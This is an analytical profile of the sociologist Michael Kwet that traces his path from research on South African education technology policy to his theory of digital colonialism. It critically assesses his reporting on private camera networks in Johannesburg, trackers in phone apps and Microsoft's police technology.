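# Michael Kwet: from research on South African schools and surveillance to a theory of digital colonialism

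## Career at Rhodes, Yale and Johannesburg, and the Tech Empire podcast

Michael Kwet is a sociologist who writes about the power that technology companies hold over poorer countries. His best-known idea is digital colonialism. In The Good Robot podcast interview *Big Tech's Colonial Takeover with Michael Kwet*, he defined it as the use of digital technology for political, economic and social control of another group, territory or nation. That control comes mainly from ownership, because whoever owns the software, hardware and network connections can set terms for everyone who depends on them. Kwet focuses on the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of them former colonies. The owners he writes about are the largest technology corporations, known as Big Tech, most of them headquartered in the United States.

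Kwet made his reputation with "Digital Colonialism: US Empire and the New Imperialism in the Global South", published in the journal *Race & Class* in 2019. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, called the article "seminal" in its notice of the issue, *The new issue of Race and Class*. Kwet has since edited a Cambridge handbook on race and surveillance (2023) and written *Digital Degrowth* (2024), about what should replace the present tech industry. Much of his work has appeared outside academic journals, and his writing often combines scholarship, reporting and campaigning. GISWatch's *Michael Kwet*, a profile from about 2021, lists the *New York Times*, Al Jazeera, *Wired* and *ROAR Magazine* among his outlets and mentions his work on activist campaigns against digital colonialism in South Africa.

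### Doctoral work at Rhodes

Kwet came to technology from women's studies. He told The Good Robot that his master's degree was in that subject and that most of his schooling was in the "third wave" of feminism and in a global view of women's lives. He did not name the university or give the year. He thinks feminism can bring intersectionality to the study of technology, meaning the analysis of how disadvantages such as those of race, sex and class combine in one person's life.

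Kwet earned his doctorate in sociology from Rhodes University in Grahamstown (now Makhanda), in South Africa's Eastern Cape. His thesis, *Digital Colonialism* (Kwet, 2019), is dated March 2019 and took him "a number of years". Michael Drewett supervised it, and Lucien van der Walt, a sociologist known for his histories of anarchism, helped in the early stages, which fits the theory Kwet ended up using. Money seems to have been tight, since he thanked South Africa's National Research Foundation for funding the research and the university's financial aid staff for finding him assistance "on numerous occasions".

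His research was on a government plan to bring digital technology quickly into every public school. He said in the interview that his wider theory grew out of studying those schools. Microsoft and the textbook publisher Pearson both had a large presence in South African education, and he began to ask why such companies wanted to be there. That question led him to look at the digital economy as a whole.

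Two concepts from the thesis recur in everything Kwet has written since: surveillance capitalism, which he sees as a large part of the problem, and Free Software, which he sees as a large part of the solution. Surveillance capitalism is business built on collecting and analysing data about people's behaviour. Kwet applies the word "surveillance" to companies as readily as to governments, so he counts a learning program that logs a pupil's every click as surveillance, just like a police camera. Free Software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it; "free" refers to liberty, not price.

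Kwet played basketball for Rhodes. Before an away game at Walter Sisulu University, which had been a black institution under apartheid, his teammates told him to bring his own toilet paper because the facilities had none. He told The Good Robot this story to contrast that campus with a law school that had a billion-dollar endowment. In *Apartheid in the Shadows* (2017), a CounterPunch article on police technology in South African cities, he reported that during the 2016 student protests against tuition fees, cameras multiplied at Rhodes until they seemed to cover the whole campus, even inside buildings, and that the management would not discuss the details. His author's note gives his institution as the "University Currently Known as Rhodes", a name that students and staff used if they objected to honouring the colonial politician Cecil Rhodes.

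### Visiting fellow at Yale

That note, dated 3 May 2017, describes Kwet as a doctoral candidate and lists no other post. By 24 November of that year he was a visiting fellow at Yale Privacy Lab, according to The Intercept's *Staggering Variety of Clandestine Trackers Found in Popular Android Apps* (2017), a report on hidden tracking software in phone apps. His connection with Yale therefore probably began between those dates, though the note is weak evidence for the earlier one, since people leave things out of author's notes. The connection began at least sixteen months before the date on his thesis.

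Yale Privacy Lab was small. Its own *Tracker Profiles* describes the lab as an initiative of the Information Society Project and a volunteer effort driven by its co-founders, Kwet and Sean O'Brien. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The secret sharers* credits both men with the study of app trackers that brought the lab into the news.

The Information Society Project is a research centre at Yale Law School. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law, founded it in 1997 and still directs it. Its members study how the internet and other information technologies affect law and society, including free speech, copyright and privacy. Some members are Yale professors. Most of the others are fellows, a title whose significance depends on the type of fellowship.

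A resident fellowship at Yale Law School's Information Society Project is close to a job. In *Information Society Project, Resident Fellowship* (2016), a call for applicants published the year before Kwet first appeared as a fellow, the school offered $47,484 a year, benefits, a travel stipend and an office. It asked fellows to produce two academic works a year and spend three full days a week on the premises, and it wanted applicants who had already finished a law degree, a doctorate or the equivalent. Yale Law School's *The Information Society Project Fellow* (2025) lists nearly the same duties, with a salary of $70,000.

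Visiting fellows applied separately, and their position is more of an affiliation. *Yale Information Society Project Resident Fellowships for 2008-2009* (2008) describes a small number of visiting fellowships for people who brought their own funding. A visiting fellow can also have a full-time post at another university. Bulelani Jili, in *Jili Bulelani CV*, lists a visiting fellowship at the Project from December 2021 and an assistant professorship at Georgetown University from August 2025. The 2008 terms may have changed before Kwet arrived, so it is unclear from them whether Yale ever paid him. He was not on Yale's faculty, and he could not have qualified as a resident fellow in 2017 under the rules of the 2016 call because he had not finished his doctorate.

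Readers could easily mistake the phrase "of Yale Law School", which often follows Kwet's name, for a professorship. The distinction doesn't count against his work. His theory came out of a South African sociology department and, judging by his thesis, owes little to American legal scholarship.

It is unclear whether he is still a Yale fellow. *Michael Kwet*, an undated profile on the website of the South African Institute of International Affairs, lists Yale as his only post, but it seems to date from around 2020. The most recent biography, from Tekano, a South African organisation that works on health inequality, does not mention Yale. It probably dates from 2024 or later, because it mentions *Digital Degrowth*. The fellowship may well have ended, though a short biography can also leave out a minor affiliation that he still holds.

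### The Johannesburg post

Kwet has also worked at the Centre for Social Change at the University of Johannesburg, which he joined as a postdoctoral researcher. His start date is unclear. GISWatch's profile from about 2021 mentions only his Yale fellowship, while *Michael Kwet*, a contributor's note from about 2022 in Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and justice, lists him at both Johannesburg and Yale. Tekano's later biography lists him as a senior researcher at the centre.

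Kwet became known internationally while affiliated with Yale, then returned to South African academic life, though he may never have really left it. Johannesburg is now the safer affiliation to cite for him.

### Tech Empire

Kwet also hosted a podcast, *Tech Empire*, which he began at Yale while he was still writing the thesis. Apple's podcast directory lists it as Yale University's *Tech Empire with Michael Kwet and Tshi Malatji* (2018), with 19 episodes between 2018 and 2022. According to its description, the show takes a global view of politics in the digital age, from Black Lives Matter to #FeesMustFall, the South African student movement against tuition fees. Chartable, a podcast tracking site, has dated summaries of 18 episodes, seven from May 2018 to April 2019 and eleven from June 2021 to April 2022. The gap of almost 26 months began the month after the date on the thesis. During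 it, in the summer of 2020, Kwet published an investigation of Microsoft's business with police forces. Malatji seems to have joined the podcast late, since the summary for 9 November 2021 names Kwet alone as host and Malatji's name first appears beside his in January 2022.

Balkin was the guest on the opening episode, on 2 May 2018. News had broken that spring that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz, and Kwet asked what the law should do about companies that hold so much information. Balkin proposes treating them as "information fiduciaries". The law requires a fiduciary to act in another person's interest, as a doctor must for a patient or a lawyer for a client. The duty exists because the patient depends on the doctor, has to reveal private things, cannot judge the doctor's work, and would be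 easy to exploit. Balkin argues that people are in much the same position with a large online company, which learns a great deal about them while they learn very little about it. He therefore thinks the law should impose similar duties on these companies, requiring them to keep data safe, keep confidences, and not use what they know about people against them.

The proposal is attractive because it extends a kind of obligation that courts already understand. But it would leave Facebook a privately owned company that earns its money from data, and Kwet and his guest, Balkin, differed widely on that point. Kwet was then writing a thesis that drew on anarchism, and in an interview with The Good Robot some years later he wanted the digital economy out of the hands of profit-seeking companies altogether. Balkin's duties are a remedy for abuse of data by whoever holds it. Kwet believes the harm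 is that a few American firms own what everyone else must use, which those duties would not change.

That first run dealt mainly with law and privacy, and three of its seven episodes had law professors as guests. In one episode, from September 2018, Kwet spoke with Mishi Choudhary, founder of the Software Freedom Law Center in India. They discussed Free Software, the Indian Supreme Court's ruling that privacy is a fundamental right, and Aadhaar, the national identity system that stores residents' fingerprints and iris scans. They were as worried about the state as about foreign companies.

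The show returned in June 2021 with a debate between Robert Pollin and Jason Hickel on climate and economic growth, and from then on it dealt more with ownership, labour and land. In November 2021 Tauriq Jenkins, Nadine Dirks and Leslie London discussed Amazon's new Cape Town headquarters, which was being built on ground sacred to indigenous people, and the resistance to it. Other episodes covered vaccine patents, socialist alternatives to the big platforms, the history of anarchism, and why laboratory-grown meat may never be cheap enough to replace slaughter. The summaries of the second run mention no law professors. Anarchism was already present in Kwet's thesis before the break, so the change in guests doesn't necessarily show that he had given up on regulation. He may have felt freer to choose guests who shared his anarchism.

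The last episode that Chartable lists, from 29 April 2022, comes closest to the centre of his theory. Billy Perrigo, a reporter at *TIME*, described how he had uncovered the conditions of content moderators in Kenya, who look at posts and videos, some of them very violent, and decide what Facebook should take down. Facebook bought this work cheaply from a contractor called Sama. Kwet holds that the digital economy divides labour along old colonial lines, with ownership and well-paid intellectual work in rich countries, and mining and menial work in poor ones. Perrigo's reporting gave him a concrete example, though one case cannot show how general the pattern is.

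### The People's Tech website

At the end of his interview with The Good Robot, Kwet said that he and some colleagues would launch a website on these issues "in the next few months". It was to be called People's Tech, after "People's Technology", a term he had coined in 2017 for free software, free hardware, decentralised networks and open standards. Bot Populi already described him as the founder of the "forthcoming" site in about 2022. Tekano's biography of him, from at least a year later, still listed PeoplesTech.org as forthcoming, and none of his published biographies mentions a launch.

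## How research on South African schools led to the idea of digital colonialism

The thesis that established Kwet's reputation is a study of education technology policy. He wanted to know which software, devices and online services the South African state planned to put into its schools, who was choosing them, and why. Surveillance is one strand of the thesis, and it came in late. The Rhodes University library record lists educational technology and the internet in education near the top of the thesis's subject headings, and surveillance and privacy near the bottom.

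### Operation Phakisa Education

"Phakisa" means "hurry up" in Sesotho. President Jacob Zuma took the method from Malaysia, whose "Big Fast Results" programme had impressed him on a visit in 2013. Officials, companies and other interested groups meet in a "lab" to draw up a plan. Zuma used the method for the ocean economy and health in 2014, and for schools in 2015.

The government had reason to hurry because it had promised in a 2004 white paper that every pupil would be able to use computers confidently by 2013, and had missed that goal. After a preparatory lab run by the World Bank, about 120 people met for four weeks at a Johannesburg hotel in September 2015, including teachers, trade unionists and staff from Microsoft, Google, Intel and Hewlett Packard. According to Kwet, a non-disclosure agreement bound everyone who attended, and when he finished his thesis the education department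 had still not told the public what the group had worked out.

Officials told Kwet that Operation Phakisa Education was only a faster way to carry out the 2004 policy, but he thinks it was a new policy. The 2004 white paper had described computer labs, while officials were now talking about cloud services, dashboards for managers, and "adaptive" software that adjusts each lesson to what it has recorded about the pupil. He therefore uses the plan's name for this whole package. That is reasonable, given that outsiders could not read the plan, but some of what he attributes to Operation Phakisa Education is what officials and company staff hoped for when he interviewed them, which is weaker evidence than a signed decision.

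### How Kwet studied the plan

In 2013 Kwet read that the ruling party was considering tablets to address a textbook crisis in Limpopo province, and he began to look at copyright and poor pupils' access to books. The government was funding a pilot project in rural schools around Cofimvaba, four hours from Rhodes, so he went there to watch meetings and teacher training. In October 2015 the project's staff told him that the Johannesburg lab had given their work little attention. On the same trip, officials described a school system built on the analysis of pupils' data. He dropped the pilot and the copyright question and made the national plan his subject.

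Kwet's evidence comes from documents and semi-structured interviews, which start from a list of questions but allow follow-ups. He held sixty interviews and used the thirty he judged most relevant and informative. He spoke to officials in the national departments of education, telecommunications and science, and in the education department of Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg. He also interviewed staff from Microsoft, Google, Pearson and IBM, people from charities that put computers into schools, and outside experts such as the security specialist Bruce Schneier. Many of the officials appear under pseudonyms. Kwet could not reach Zuma or his education minister, so he relied on speeches. He admits that he covered only national policy and that the department's negotiations with Microsoft were closed to researchers.

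He interpreted all this through anarchism and the Free Software philosophy. By anarchism he means challenging relationships of authority and seeking to abolish those that cannot be justified. He took the Free Software philosophy from the programmer Richard Stallman and from Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia University who extended Stallman's argument from programs to the whole digital ecosystem of software, hardware and network connections.

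Kwet uses the example of an electronic book to explain how control over one part of that ecosystem can cancel freedom in another. A publisher can add code that stops readers from copying the book. If the reading program is Free Software, readers can change it to remove the restriction. But if the book sits on a company's server, changing the program doesn't help, because the company decides who gets the file. Amazon once erased George Orwell's *1984* from the devices of customers who had paid for it.

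That is why People's Technology, Kwet's name for the alternative, covers more than software. One of his examples is FreedomBox, which Moglen and colleagues launched in 2010. It is software for a small, cheap server that a family or school can run itself, so that it keeps its own data instead of handing it to Google. Kwet concedes that decentralised tools still need money, better security and far more users, but he thinks free operating systems are ready for schools now. Kwet (2020) later published a practical guide to the idea, *Peoples Tech*, with the South African campaign group Right2Know.

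Much of the thesis's argument depends on this framework. Kwet calls company-owned software and cloud services "authoritarian" because their users can't inspect or change them, so a school that installs Microsoft Windows has, almost by definition, installed authoritarian technology. He did not measure the technology's effects on pupils, and argues that nobody could test its effects on the whole country before the whole country used it. His interviews are better evidence of what officials intended and of how little some of them had thought about the alternatives.

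### What he found

By 2018 Microsoft had school agreements in five of the nine provinces, and Google was its most likely rival. The models of teaching also came from the United States. Alister Payne, whose company sells only Google's services to schools, complained to Kwet that the school-leaving examination tested pupils on Microsoft Word and Excel instead of word processing and spreadsheets in general. Payne had a commercial interest in saying so, but the distinction is a good one, because pupils who learn one company's product are likely to become its customers later.

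A policy that the cabinet approved in February 2007 should have prevented this. It set a preference for free and open-source software across the public sector. Departments were to choose it unless a proprietary product was "demonstrated to be significantly superior", and to give reasons if they did not. The papers that led up to the policy argued that free software would save licence fees, build local skills and let the state check programs for hidden foreign access.

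Eight years later, officials hardly seemed to feel bound by the policy. One in the telecommunications department told Kwet that there was no mandated policy, and one in the education department said there was "no obligation". A Gauteng official knew the rule but said that most departments chose Microsoft for the technical support. That is a legitimate reason, and the policy allows exceptions, so a Microsoft contract does not by itself break it. Kwet's stronger evidence is his account of two other responses. Officials in four departments made it clear to him that the government was having no substantive discussion of free software for the plan, and a Microsoft employee thought it "inappropriate" to tell him which provinces had signed.

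Kwet explains the officials' choices by corporate influence and ignorance. He contrasts South Africa with an account of New York state in which a "shadow elite" of former technology executives took government jobs and promoted their old industry's products from inside. In South Africa, he says, companies instead paid for teacher training, sponsored conferences and funded the charities that advised schools. One anonymous interviewee thought that a few lunches and a workshop in the Kruger Park were enough to influence officials. Kwet also found that two education officials who were planning to give children electronic books could say little or nothing about digital rights management, the software that restricts copying of such books. His evidence for influence is circumstantial, since he acknowledges that he could not observe private dealings. His evidence for ignorance is much stronger because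 it comes from the officials' own answers.

The thesis describes plans to monitor pupils. The education department was building its own cloud, with a system that would log pupils' work. A telecommunications official said it would also store their browsing habits. Microsoft had proposed giving each pupil one account for life, which would let the department follow them through university and into work, but the government had not adopted the idea. Another official said the department would mostly study general patterns of use and would look at individuals only within a school or district.

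A system that records when pupils receive and finish their work would also monitor teachers, since it shows what work they have set. A separate dashboard from the Michael & Susan Dell Foundation, an American charity, already covered about 10.5 million pupils in 2018. School administrators entered data weekly, so it was not live surveillance. But in a government brochure, one head teacher praised it for showing each teacher's performance and helping to "inform salary increases".

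Kwet predicted that these choices would entrench American companies and bring constant monitoring into schools. The first prediction was already partly true when he wrote, although any single company may be less entrenched than he implies. Payne told him that Google's Chromebook laptops had gone from nothing to 51% of American sales in two years, so schools can evidently change supplier quickly, even if they only switch from one American company to another.

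The second half depended on a rollout that had barely begun. According to a government count from December 2017, at most 65% of schools were online and only 8% had broadband. Gauteng had wanted "paperless" classrooms in 3,000 schools by 2018, at a cost of R17 billion, but the Treasury did not provide the money. A Dell Foundation employee doubted that a live national system would exist any time soon. In 2016 a Pearson employee had guessed that adaptive learning was five or ten years away, which would mean 2026 at the latest. By the thesis's own figures, most schools could not yet have run the system that Kwet feared, and the thesis ends in 2018, too early to tell whether the forecast came true.

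### The warning in *First Monday*

Kwet published "Operation Phakisa Education: Why a Secret?" in the online journal *First Monday* on 4 December 2017, before finishing his doctorate. He argues that the plan was likely to have a chilling effect, meaning that people who know they are being watched become more careful about what they say and look up. He also objects that it threatened teachers' autonomy and that the public had not given informed consent. Four days later, the newspaper Mail & Guardian published *Big Brother set to watch each pupil* (2017), a comment piece on the plan that drew on interviews with policymakers.

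In a passage of the article that Balslev quotes in *the shortcomings of educators*, Kwet notes that teachers had kept resisting fingerprint-style attendance checks, classroom inspections and performance-linked pay. Black teachers had lived with hostile inspectors under apartheid. In the thesis, Kwet argues that cloud software could introduce all of these measures in another way, because a laptop that logs its user's activity makes the fingerprint reader and the inspector unnecessary. The worry is plausible, and the head teacher's remark about salaries supports it.

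The evidence for a chilling effect on pupils is thinner. The thesis relies mainly on research with adults, such as Jon Penney's finding that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Kwet acknowledges that the few studies done in schools were almost all about cameras. Children may react the same way to learning software, but nobody had shown that they do.

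### Why were the companies there?

Kwet moved from studying school software to the wider digital economy because he wondered why such large companies put so much effort into the schools of a fairly poor country. He told The Good Robot that Microsoft had a "small army" of teacher trainers there.

In 2002 Microsoft offered its software free to every South African school, and about six thousand had it by 2004. Google also gave schools its education programs for free. According to Payne, Google earns its money later and indirectly, by bringing children into its "environment". Google's country director in South Africa said in 2016 that a growing internet market had more potential customers every second. Kwet adds that children who learn on Windows may grow up to write programs for Windows. On this account, schools give the companies a way into the rest of the economy.

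### The five parts of digital colonialism

Kwet's theory starts from the digital ecosystem, which he compares to colonial railways in Africa. Those railways often ran straight from the mines and farms of the interior to the ports, because their builders wanted to export goods and had little interest in connecting African towns. Kwet thinks that American companies have similarly designed digital technology to serve themselves, and that control of software, hardware and networks gives rise to five kinds of domination. He set these out in the thesis and, more briefly, in the *Race & Class* article, both of which use South Africa as a case study. The article reuses some of the thesis's wording, including a line that the Institute of Race Relations (2019) quoted in its notice of the issue: "Instead of the conquest of land, Big tech corporations are colonising digital technology".

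**Economic domination** comes from owning what others need. The owner can charge them rent, collect data about them and use that data to sell advertising. Kwet reports that Google took about 70% of South Africa's online advertising revenue, while the country's own media got 8%. A shorter piece in *Viewpoint* (Kwet, 2019) described Google and Facebook as a threat to the survival of local media.

His other case, Uber, is less straightforward. Uber takes 25% of each fare, which Kwet counts as money extracted by a foreign corporation. But he also cites an estimate that Uber recovered only about 41% of its costs, with investors paying the rest. If so, foreign investors were subsidising South African taxi rides at the time. It was still only a prediction that Uber would extract money later, once it had driven out its rivals and raised its prices.

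**Imperial control** is power over what people can do with the technology. Kwet takes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig the idea that "code is law", meaning that a program permits some actions and prevents others, much as a law does. When an American company writes the code, it makes rules for people in other countries who have no vote on them. A clear South African example is Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave poor users free access to a small set of websites chosen by Facebook, including Facebook itself. But governments could still overrule the code when they wanted to, and several countries stopped Free Basics, as Kwet notes of India.

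**Global surveillance capitalism** is the spread of the business of collecting people's data into poorer countries. Kwet argues that a few companies come to dominate it because people join the network that others already use, which gives its owner more data, and machine learning works better with more data. The equipment is also very expensive, and he compares it to the deep gold reefs of the Witwatersrand, which only large mining companies could afford to work. His main South African case is the plan for schools, whose history he traces back to apartheid, when IBM supplied machines for the census and the racial classification of the population. Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, and in the ten years before 1985 police arrested more than 637,000 of them for being without identity documents.

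The comparison is serious, but Google, unlike the apartheid state, does not use force. Kwet's best answer is that a pupil can hardly refuse a device that the school hands out with the software already installed.

**Imperial state surveillance** involves spy agencies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency obtained data from companies including Microsoft and Google. Any country that relies on those companies therefore exposes its people to American intelligence. Kwet's South African example is the Legal Resources Centre, a human rights law clinic that the British agency GCHQ spied on. The case shows that Western agencies took an interest in South Africans who posed no obvious threat, but not that the data came from an American technology company or that anyone had used data from schools. Kwet claims only that there is "reason to be concerned",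 which seems about right.

**Tech hegemony** is the power to make one vision of the future look like the only one. In the article, Kwet says that American elites have persuaded people to accept the elites' conception of digital society. In South Africa this vision took the form of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase popularised by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. In 2018 the deputy education minister, Enver Surty, defended spending on digital schools to members of parliament while some schools still needed toilets. He said that both had to happen together, and that the country must not be left behind in the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

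I find no way to test this last part as Kwet states it.

Kwet treats anyone's agreement with the vision as evidence of its power. He even counts Adam Habib, then head of the University of the Witwatersrand, as having accepted it, although Habib had publicly complained that South Africans were not debating the new technology. Surty may have been repeating a slogan or honestly judged that rural children would lose out by waiting.

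### How new was the idea?

Kwet describes the thesis as the first doctoral study of digital colonialism. That may well be true, but the idea is much older. In 1969 the American scholar Herbert Schiller argued in *Mass Communications and American Empire* that US broadcasting and communications extended American power abroad.

Kwet's own sources count against his broader claim that intellectuals had missed how American control of code takes sovereignty away from other countries. In 2004 a South African presidential commission wrote that open-source software gives a country "sovereignty and direct control" over its systems, and worried about Microsoft's ties to the US government. That same year, an advisory council described the local industry as "outposts" of foreign companies. Kwet quotes both with approval. His contribution was to connect these worries to Moglen's account of the digital ecosystem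 and to the history of colonial rule, and to work out the combined argument in detail for one country.

### The technology precinct at Wits

In September 2016 the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), one of South Africa's leading universities, opened its Tshimologong Precinct in central Johannesburg, a R40 million centre for training programmers and starting companies. The city and the province were partners. Microsoft provided software, and an associated "App Factory" paid interns to write Windows apps. IBM opened a research laboratory there as part of a $70 million investment, and the consultancy Accenture helped pay to train 6,000 young people.

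Kwet told The Good Robot that this was a kind of "infrastructure debt", although there is no loan. The university needs a building and equipment it cannot easily afford, and the companies can supply them for what he called "pennies" by their standards. In return, he argues, the university teaches their products and avoids criticising them, because nobody wants to antagonise a donor. He finds this especially hard to excuse in a country whose policy favours free software.

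The money and the products are well documented. Kwet also searched the precinct's documents and websites and found almost no mention of Free Software, but he doesn't establish that the money was the reason. He cites nobody at the precinct who wanted to teach free software or criticise Microsoft but felt unable to, and he told The Good Robot that the training was not exclusively in Microsoft's products. His interviews suggest another explanation. Government officials who had not received a building from a company also ignored the 2007 policy, mostly because they knew little about it or wanted technical support. Wits might have taught much the same courses without the gifts. To show that the gifts influenced the teaching, Kwet would need a similar centre that had refused company money and taught something different, or a record of someone at Wits holding back for fear of losing the money.

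## Surveillance reporting and the Cambridge handbook

In his thesis, Kwet warned about software that most South African schools could not yet run, but his journalism covered systems that companies were already installing or selling, such as street cameras, trackers in phone apps, and software for police and prisons. He drew much of it from material that companies and officials had released, including promotional videos, slide shows and privacy policies, and added interviews where he could get them. This material is good evidence of what the makers want a product to do, but weaker evidence of who uses it and with what results.

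### The cameras in Parkhurst

Parkhurst is a mostly white suburb of Johannesburg with about 5,000 residents. Two of Kwet's articles open with almost the same statement that "beggars and vagrants" are not welcome there. The phrase echoes the suburb's security website, where residents were told in 2016 not to feed such people or give them money.

Parkhurst made national news as the first South African suburb with fibre-optic internet in its homes. Kwet argued in CounterPunch in 2017 that journalists had missed the reason for installing it. The chair of the residents' association said the main aim was surveillance, which needed a fast connection to carry video sharp enough for computers to use. Kwet's most striking evidence was a promotional video for iSentry, the software the suburb wanted for its cameras, in which the program picks out a young black beggar and armed police force him to the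 ground. Kwet thought the scene was staged, so it shows whom the sellers imagined as a suspect but little about how the software behaved. He quoted no reply from the companies.

Kwet had much more material by November 2019, when VICE published his *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in South Africa*. He had interviewed residents, some identified by pseudonyms, as well as a marketing manager at the fibre company Vumatel, the head of a private security firm and a data protection regulator. Ricky Croock, chief executive of the camera company Vumacam, answered his questions but refused to go on the record.

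The article describes how iSentry flags "unusual" behaviour. A camera films one spot for a long time until the software has learned what normally happens there. The software then raises an alarm when something departs from that pattern, such as a person loitering, and moves the video to the top of the queue in a control room. A guard dismisses the alarm, passes it on or labels it ("single person", "taxi"). The system uses these responses to adjust what it treats as normal for that camera.

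Vumacam wanted to connect the separate camera systems of many suburbs. Until then, local cameras could not follow a thief who drove into the next suburb. Vumacam sent all the video to one data centre, so its customers could follow a car or a person between suburbs, and charged security companies for access. It could also read number plates and search recordings for details such as a red shirt. TechCentral reported that Vumatel owned 51% of the company and Imfezeko, the Croock family's investment firm, owned 49%, and that they planned to spend about R500 million on covering Johannesburg.

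Kwet's case for using the word "apartheid" relies heavily on an iSentry log from the day shift of 14 October 2014. The log recorded 14 incidents involving 28 "suspicious" people, all of them black, in suburbs where most residents were white. The 28 included an electrician leaving work and builders unloading bricks. Meredith Broussard, who writes about the failings of artificial intelligence, told Kwet that software trained on a mostly white neighbourhood will treat black and brown people as anomalies. If guards are more likely to suspect black people, the software will learn the same bias from their decisions.

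The log is a small sample, covering one shift two years before Vumacam existed. Kwet compares the people in it with the suburb's residents, but it would be better to compare them with everyone who walked past the cameras. If residents mostly drove and workers mostly came on foot, nearly all the passers-by may have been black too. To show that the software is biased, someone would have to count who walked past over several months and whom it flagged. Even if the software was not biased, the burden fell on black workers, and the security companies watched some of them closely for doing their jobs.

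The cameras' purpose is the strongest basis for the comparison with apartheid. In 2014 Parkhurst's security manager told residents that guards would stop and search people who "look out of place", and that the suburb had to control outsiders. Thami Nkosi, of the campaign group Right2Know, called Vumacam a new *dompas* ("dumb pass"), black South Africans' name for the apartheid passbook. But the passbook was compulsory, while another speaker in Parkhurst admitted that nobody on the street had to answer a guard's questions. He added that men with bulletproof vests and big guns could be intimidating, and that he would treat silence as suspicious.

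Kwet accepts that residents face real crime but doubts that cameras prevent it. Croock's earlier company advertised a 95% fall in crime in one suburb, while a Vumacam manager put the fall there at 80%. A member of another residents' association could not remember the cameras stopping a crime in progress once in four and a half years, although he found the recordings very useful afterwards.

Vumacam fits Kwet's theory of digital colonialism less well. Its owners were South African, iSentry's first customer was the Australian military, and the program that searched the recordings came from Israel. The case is better evidence about race and private policing inside South Africa than about American control of the country.

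### The networks since 2019

Vumacam grew much more slowly than it had promised. In 2019 it had 2,000 cameras and said it would have 15,000 by the end of the year. An MIT Technology Review investigation, which 1619 Education republished, counted just over 6,600 in 2022. Its reporters still described an "entirely privatized mass surveillance operation", which broadly supports Kwet's account. A lecture by Hunter (2022), who called Vumacam a new and possibly unprecedented model of private surveillance, also broadly supports it. Hunter thanks Kwet for his help, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

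The police have since gained easier access to cameras. Vumacam said publicly in 2019 that officers would need a subpoena for its data. ITWeb reported in *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026) that the Gauteng government gave police access to cameras in September 2026 to help find whoever had murdered nine women east of Johannesburg. ITWeb tagged the story with Vumacam's name. The province also has its own network, which cost R124 million, but Moyo reported in *Vandals target Gauteng's CCTV camera network* (2026) that thieves and vandals had disabled several of its cameras.

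Kwet had also reported a plan to extend Vumacam to Alexandra, a poor black township. The company was at least active there by June 2026, when *Vumacam helps recover hijacked vehicle in Alexandra* (Davison, 2026) described its part in finding a stolen car. The article reads like a company announcement. The search began with a video taken by a driver stuck in traffic.

In 2017 Kwet complained that smart policing had "escaped public conversation", but people now debate it publicly. In *Beyond broken cameras*, Khosa (2026) wants South Africa to use AI to search camera footage for missing people, with women's safety in mind. A month later, in *Watching the watchers*, Adams (2026) objected that Cape Town was expanding its cameras with only vague safeguards. Kwet proposed a ban on video analytics in public places. He would now have to defend it against people who want the software to find a murderer,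 which is a harder argument than the one about beggars in Parkhurst.

### Trackers in phone apps

Kwet's work with Sean O'Brien on phone apps at Yale Privacy Lab is his most systematic investigation, partly because other people built the scanning tool. Fang explains in *Android's Watching You. Now You Can Watch Back* that the French non-profit Exodus Privacy wrote the software that scanned the apps, and Yale studied the results.

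App makers often add code from other companies, for example to show advertisements or report crashes, and some of that code also tracks the user. Exodus collected "signatures" of known trackers, such as a distinctive string of characters, and searched for them in more than 300 Android apps. It found 44 different trackers. Privacy Lab wrote profiles of 25 of them, and about three-quarters of the apps contained at least one, according to The Register's *Surprise* (2017). Yale Alumni Magazine reported that the language app Duolingo had 13.

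A signature shows that an app contains tracking code but does not by itself reveal what data left a particular phone, and 300 apps cannot represent all the apps in Google's store. The team could not test iPhone apps, though tracking companies advertised versions of their code for them.

The companies' replies to The Intercept mostly confirmed the findings. Google acknowledged that its advertising services link the data they collect to a persistent identifier for each user, and Spotify said that it took privacy seriously. Fidzup, a French firm, had advertised a way to locate shoppers by playing a tone that only their phones could detect. A spokesman said that Fidzup had stopped using this method two years earlier, although its website still described it. He confirmed that the company could use Wi-Fi to track which aisles a shopper visited and for how long.

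Three weeks later, in *The Targets of Mobile Apps*, Kwet and O'Brien (2017) applied the findings to health. They wrote about Pregnancy+, an app with more than five million downloads that invited women to record their blood pressure, their baby's kicks and notes from the doctor. It contained trackers from Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Kwet and O'Brien call such trackers "clandestine", but "unnoticed" would be fairer here, since they also report that Philips, which owned the app, named the tracking companies in its privacy policy. They reasonably worried that insurers might one day use such data, but gave no example of it happening.

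Kwet returned to shops in a New York Times opinion piece in June 2019 about Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters that let a store follow a shopper's phone to within about a metre. According to IAPP's *Op-ed*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals, his main point was that shoppers cannot consent to tracking if they don't know that the beacons exist. The same argument applies to the trackers in apps, and it is stronger than anything he says about future harm because people already lack this knowledge.

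### Microsoft, the police and prisons

Kwet's best-known investigation appeared in The Intercept on 14 July 2020, seven weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. It covered Microsoft's trade in carceral technology, meaning technology made for police, prisons and other forms of confinement or control. Microsoft declined to comment.

The main product was the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft began building with the New York police around 2009. It combines camera feeds, number-plate readings, emergency calls and arrest records so that officers can search them. By 2016 it had collected two billion images of number plates and was receiving video from more than 9,000 cameras. Kwet relied partly on a paper by New York police officers for these details. He also interviewed officials in Atlanta and Detroit, where police camera networks used Genetec's software and ran on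 Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

Microsoft also offered a system that equipped patrol cars for surveillance, with a camera on the roof and a reader that could check 5,000 number plates a minute. The system reached Cape Town and Durban. Kwet later told The Good Robot that people knew about the Durban car only because someone had posted a video of it on YouTube. He thought the South African rollout showed that Microsoft saw Africa as a place to experiment. That seems doubtful, since the company had already built its much larger surveillance system in New York and promoted the car at an American police event in 2015.

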